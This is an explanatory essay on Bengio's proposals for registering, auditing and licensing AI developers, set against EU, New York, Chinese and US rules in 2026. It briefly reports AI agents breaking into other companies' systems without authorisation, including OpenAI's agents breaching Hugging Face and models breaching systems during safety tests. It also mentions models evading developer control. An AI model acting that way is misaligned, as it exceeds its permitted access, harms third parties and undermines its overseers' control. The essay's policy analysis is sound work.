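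The news agency AFP interviewed Bengio on 15 September. *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026), published by RTL Today, cites OpenAI's disclosure that a swarm of its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without authorisation in July. Bengio sees this kind of autonomous action as the central threat, and he warned that agents could get into any company. The breach is much better evidence than he had in 2023, when he had to rely mostly on hypothetical cases, because it shows agents doing serious things that nobody had authorised. But AFP does not report that OpenAI was unable to stop them, which would be loss of control in the full sense, so "preview" is a fair description of the breach.

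The headline is slightly stronger than the quotation beneath it. Bengio said there was a reason that companies "are saying this is going too fast, that we're losing control". He clearly agreed, but he was describing what the companies said. CBS News followed with *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* on 24 November.

Bengio is optimistic that someone can build safe AI, but he is alarmed by what companies are building in the meantime. He told Wiblin that he could not promise LawZero would be ready in time, but that even a 1 per cent chance of everyone dying was reason enough to try.

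## The call to register, audit and certify AI developers

A safer kind of AI protects people only if developers use it, and Bengio did not want to leave that choice to them alone. In the BBC interview, he asked governments to register, track and audit AI developers. As Pringle quotes him, he wanted certification only for "people who are close to these systems". *Bengio, Too, Anxious About AI Risks* extended this demand to computer scientists in general, most of whom do not work closely with powerful AI systems.

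Within two months, Bengio expanded these brief demands into a detailed programme for the US Senate. Governments have since adopted some of its proposals, mostly the milder ones.

### What each duty does

Registration means telling a public authority that one is building a certain kind of AI system. Registration alone doesn't restrict what a company does, but officials need to know that a company exists before they can inspect it. Tracking keeps their information up to date when, for example, a company starts a much larger training run.

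In an audit, someone independent of the developer examines the company or its system. The auditor may find serious faults, but the response depends on whether anyone has the power to act on the report.

A certificate confirms that a person or product meets a standard. If certification is voluntary, people without a certificate can still do the work. Licensing is stricter because the developer first needs permission, which an authority can refuse or revoke. In the quoted parts of the interview, Bengio did not ask for licences. Apart from certification, he mainly wanted governments to know what was going on.

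### Aircraft, cars and medicines

Bengio described tracking and auditing as "just the minimum thing we do" in industries such as aircraft, cars and pharmaceuticals. Those industries usually face more than tracking and auditing. A drug company has to go to the regulator before testing a new medicine on people and needs approval before selling it. Aviation authorities approve an airliner's design before it carries passengers, and they license its pilots. American car makers certify for themselves that new models meet federal safety standards, but European authorities approve each new type of car before it goes on sale.

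The comparison therefore shows that Bengio's demands were modest, but it is weaker evidence that they would work. Engineers know how much load a wing has to bear, and a drug trial measures a drug's effects on a particular illness. A language model has no single use for which an authority could approve it, and experts have no accepted test of whether people can keep control of a very capable system. An auditor can check whether a developer followed its own safety procedures, but that gives less assurance of safety than a crash test does.

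Bengio's Senate testimony contains a possible reply, taken from the journalist Kelsey Piper, that nobody would let a plane take off if experts disagreed as much about whether it would land safely. By that reasoning, the lack of a good test is a reason to withhold permission. However, aviation experts can draw on a long record of flights and crashes, while AI experts are arguing about a kind of catastrophe that has never happened. Piper's argument also supports licensing, which is much more than Bengio had asked for in May.

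### The Senate testimony

By the time Bengio testified to senators on 25 July 2023, his proposals included licensing. He told them that an AI system could do major harm only under certain conditions, and that governments could influence four of them: who has access to the system, how well its goals match people's intentions, how intelligent it is, and how much it can do in the world.

Most of his demands addressed one of these conditions:

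- **Registration** would apply to advanced AI systems trained with more than a specified amount of compute. Bengio named no figure.
- **Licences** would be necessary for companies and people with access to highly capable systems. Above a critical level of ability, only licence holders could obtain the source code or the trained model.
- **Documentation** of the development process and the safety analysis would be due before training, before deployment and afterwards, so that auditors had something to check.
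- **Independent audits** would evaluate potential harm against mandatory standards, and criminal law would restrict or prohibit systems with dangerous capabilities.

In May, Bengio presented the rules of other industries as a standard for AI to reach, but in July he wanted AI to receive more scrutiny than the pharmaceutical, transport and nuclear industries do. He also wanted minimum standards worldwide, with trade barriers to press countries to comply, and a UN agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

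The change from certificates to licences made the demand about individuals more useful. Ethical training would not help a well-meaning engineer who doesn't know how to control a system, or deter the angry individual whom Bengio had described to the BBC. Restricting access might help in both cases, provided nobody leaks or publishes the model. Bengio compared the licences to those of airline pilots and to security clearances, which depend on skill and trustworthiness. But unlike an airliner, a model can be copied, and anyone with enough computers can run the copy.

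### A worked example

Regulators like training compute as a trigger because developers can estimate it before they start. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, uses the standard approximation

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable connection strengths in the network) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The 6 comes from the way networks learn. For each token, the network does about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Some models use only part of the network for each token, and for these N counts only the active parameters.

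Meta gives the necessary numbers for its largest Llama 3 model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations,

which matches Meta's own figure. The rule also fits an example in the European Commission's guidelines, as PPC Land reported it: a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens took 7.5 × 10^22 operations.

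According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model is as capable as the most advanced ones if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Act classes such models as having "systemic risk". Training Meta's model took nearly four times the threshold.

The official text in the European Commission's *Article 52* gives the developer at most two weeks to notify the Commission after the model crosses the threshold or the developer learns that it will. A developer planning a model of this size can do the multiplication above, so the duty to notify could arise before training begins. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission decides whether it is. The Commission also publishes a list of the models with systemic risk.

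After that, the developer has to evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and to assess and reduce its risks. It also has to report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and misuse. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that don't comply. Meta has until 2 August 2027 for this model because it released the model before the duties took effect in August 2025.

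Meta made the model available for anyone to download, but this does not exempt the company from these duties. Bengio's 2023 proposal would have barred the public release of any model above the critical level of ability. The difference matters for misuse because, under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies an existing model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Meta's model, that is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, far more than a person would need to train away its safeguards.

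Compute is also an imperfect measure of danger. The sudden jump that Bengio feared most in 2023 would come from a better algorithm, which may need less compute. The EU partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, but someone first has to notice what the model can do.

### Registration in late 2026

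New York will register companies, which is closer to what Bengio told the BBC than the EU's registration of models is. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the state's law on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets its threshold for a "frontier model" at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A model can therefore count as a systemic risk in the EU without being a frontier model in New York. Meta's 405-billion-parameter model, for example, falls well short of the New York threshold. The act places its heaviest duties on frontier-model developers with annual revenues above $500 million.

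The registration rule in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars these companies from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. They must give their names, addresses, main owners and contacts, renew the statement every two years and help pay for the office that supervises them. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed.

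The statement contains nothing about whether the company's models are safe, so the requirement differs from licensing, though it sounds similar. The specific penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid share of the office's costs. A year of daily penalties comes to $365,000, less than 0.1 per cent of the revenue at which the rule applies. Large companies will probably comply anyway, because registering is easy and being caught would be embarrassing.

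New York's tracking provisions are more substantial. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, large developers must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. Developers also have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that causes injury. The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers both of Bengio's main fears: expert help with weapons of mass destruction and a model that evades its developer's control.

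China's Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, instead require companies to file their algorithms with the authorities and carry out a security assessment if their services could shape public opinion or mobilise people. The measures do not apply to systems that a developer has not yet offered to the public, so a modest chatbot with many users may have to register while a far more capable unreleased model does not.

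### Audits, certificates and early access

Outside audits have made less progress in law. The first version of New York's RAISE Act required large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their safety protocols, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The legislature replaced that version in 2026. Large developers now have to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved with each new model. A company that made little use of outside evaluators would have to disclose this, but would not obviously break the law.

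California's law requires the same safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The EU makes developers responsible for evaluating their models, and the Commission does not list an outside audit among the basic duties for models with systemic risk.

At the largest American AI companies, the closest equivalent to the audits Bengio called for is voluntary. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). In early December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year "to monitor model safety", in the White House's words (Reuters, *Trump's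 AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post).

Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies are due to hire auditors by 31 December but to have minimum internal standards in place only by 31 January, so an auditor could start before there is much to audit against. The companies also choose their own auditors. Financial auditors work under a similar arrangement, but they follow established accounting standards and answer to regulators. Bengio had asked the Senate for mandatory standards, but the accord is a voluntary guideline.

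The call to certify individuals has had the least influence. Neither New York's law nor the duties the Commission lists for models with systemic risk require a developer's engineers to have ethical training or a certificate.

Licensing has met open resistance in Washington. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which lets the federal government examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026) notes that participation is voluntary. According to Your AI Reference (2026), an earlier draft allowed 90 days, and the final text explicitly disclaims mandatory licensing. The National Security Agency will test the models' "advanced cyber capabilities" in a classified process, so the government will gain some of the knowledge Bengio wanted it to have, but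 the public will learn little.

### Research and products

In remarks that Pringle quoted alongside Bengio's, LeCun was "all for regulating products that get in the hands of people" but opposed any regulation of research and development, which he thought would only reduce the knowledge needed to make AI better and safer. China's measures distinguish between products and research roughly as he wanted.

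The distinction works well for cars, which endanger few people before they reach the road, but less well for medicines. Testing a drug can kill people, so regulators supervise the research as well as the product. By 2026 there was evidence that AI resembles medicines in this respect. Nolan (2026) reported in August that Meta had become the third major laboratory, after Anthropic and OpenAI, to disclose that one of its models had breached another company's systems during safety testing. No customer was using the models at the time, so a law that applied only to products would not have covered these incidents.

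Rules for development need not burden most researchers either. *UberWeb* estimates that training Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B took 1.7 × 10^24 operations, about a sixth of the EU's threshold. New York also exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

But LeCun's objection is persuasive against one part of Bengio's Senate testimony. Bengio proposed strict requirements, or even bans, on developing highly advanced AI that might acquire its own goals, until there was clear evidence of safety. He gave reinforcement learning as an example. Researchers would have had to find much of the evidence of safety without building the systems. Bengio's answer was to fund safety research in secure laboratories under international oversight, which might preserve some of the knowledge LeCun worried about losing. Legislators have not adopted the bans Bengio proposed. New York's law treats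 reinforcement learning as an ordinary part of development and counts it towards the compute threshold.

### Large firms and small ones

Licensing could also protect the companies that already dominate AI. A firm with thousands of employees can pay for lawyers and safety reports and wait a long time for permission, but a start-up may not be able to. Bengio asked the senators how to regulate access without concentrating power in a few unelected individuals or large companies. He proposed requiring a substantial fraction of licence holders to spread the benefits of AI, through public funding or a commitment to global public goods.

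Publicly funded laboratories would help distribute the benefits of AI, but they would not make a licence any easier for a small company to get, and the large firms could keep their lead. New York's revenue threshold deals with the cost to small companies more directly, but it means lighter supervision for a small company that builds something dangerous.

Small companies can also lose out without any licensing. The administration did not publish its framework for reviewing models before release, and Nolan reported that critics feared Washington was quietly deciding who would get a head start. On 9 September a coalition of advocates asked Trump to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The entrenchment objection is strongest against rules that are expensive or secret, but a licensing law can publish its criteria. Such a law might treat small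 firms more fairly than a voluntary arrangement whose terms they can't read.

### The speech to the Security Council

Two weeks after that letter, Bengio asked for considerably more than he had in 2023. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, which he posted on 23 September 2026, he called for governments to license frontier AI as they license medicine, aviation and nuclear energy. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system was safe to train, and then that it was safe to deploy. They would also have to report all security incidents, using a common definition and a shared reporting system. Existing reporting deadlines differ. According to JD Supra, New York allows 72 hours, while California allows 15 days unless the danger is imminent.

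Bengio's Senate testimony called for developers to document their safety analysis before training so that others could check it, but his UN speech called for them to prove safety before training. Taken literally, this would stop the training of new frontier models, because he also told the Council that the companies had no convincing technical solutions to the risks. It would amount to a pause like the one he supported in March 2023, except that it would last until developers could prove safety instead of ending on a set date.

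Bengio also wanted compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that has to pay for the damage a model causes has a reason to inspect its developer and charge more for careless work, so the developer would pay for a risk before anything went wrong. This could work for harms like breaches of other companies' systems, where somebody can identify the victim and estimate the loss. It would work much less well for catastrophes, because insurers have no past losses on which to base a price and no company could pay for a disaster on the scale Bengio fears. Nuclear power has a milder version of this problem, and many countries cap what a plant's operator has to cover.

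Insurance also depends on victims being able to make a claim. New York's law creates no private right to sue over violations, so a victim there would have to rely on other laws.
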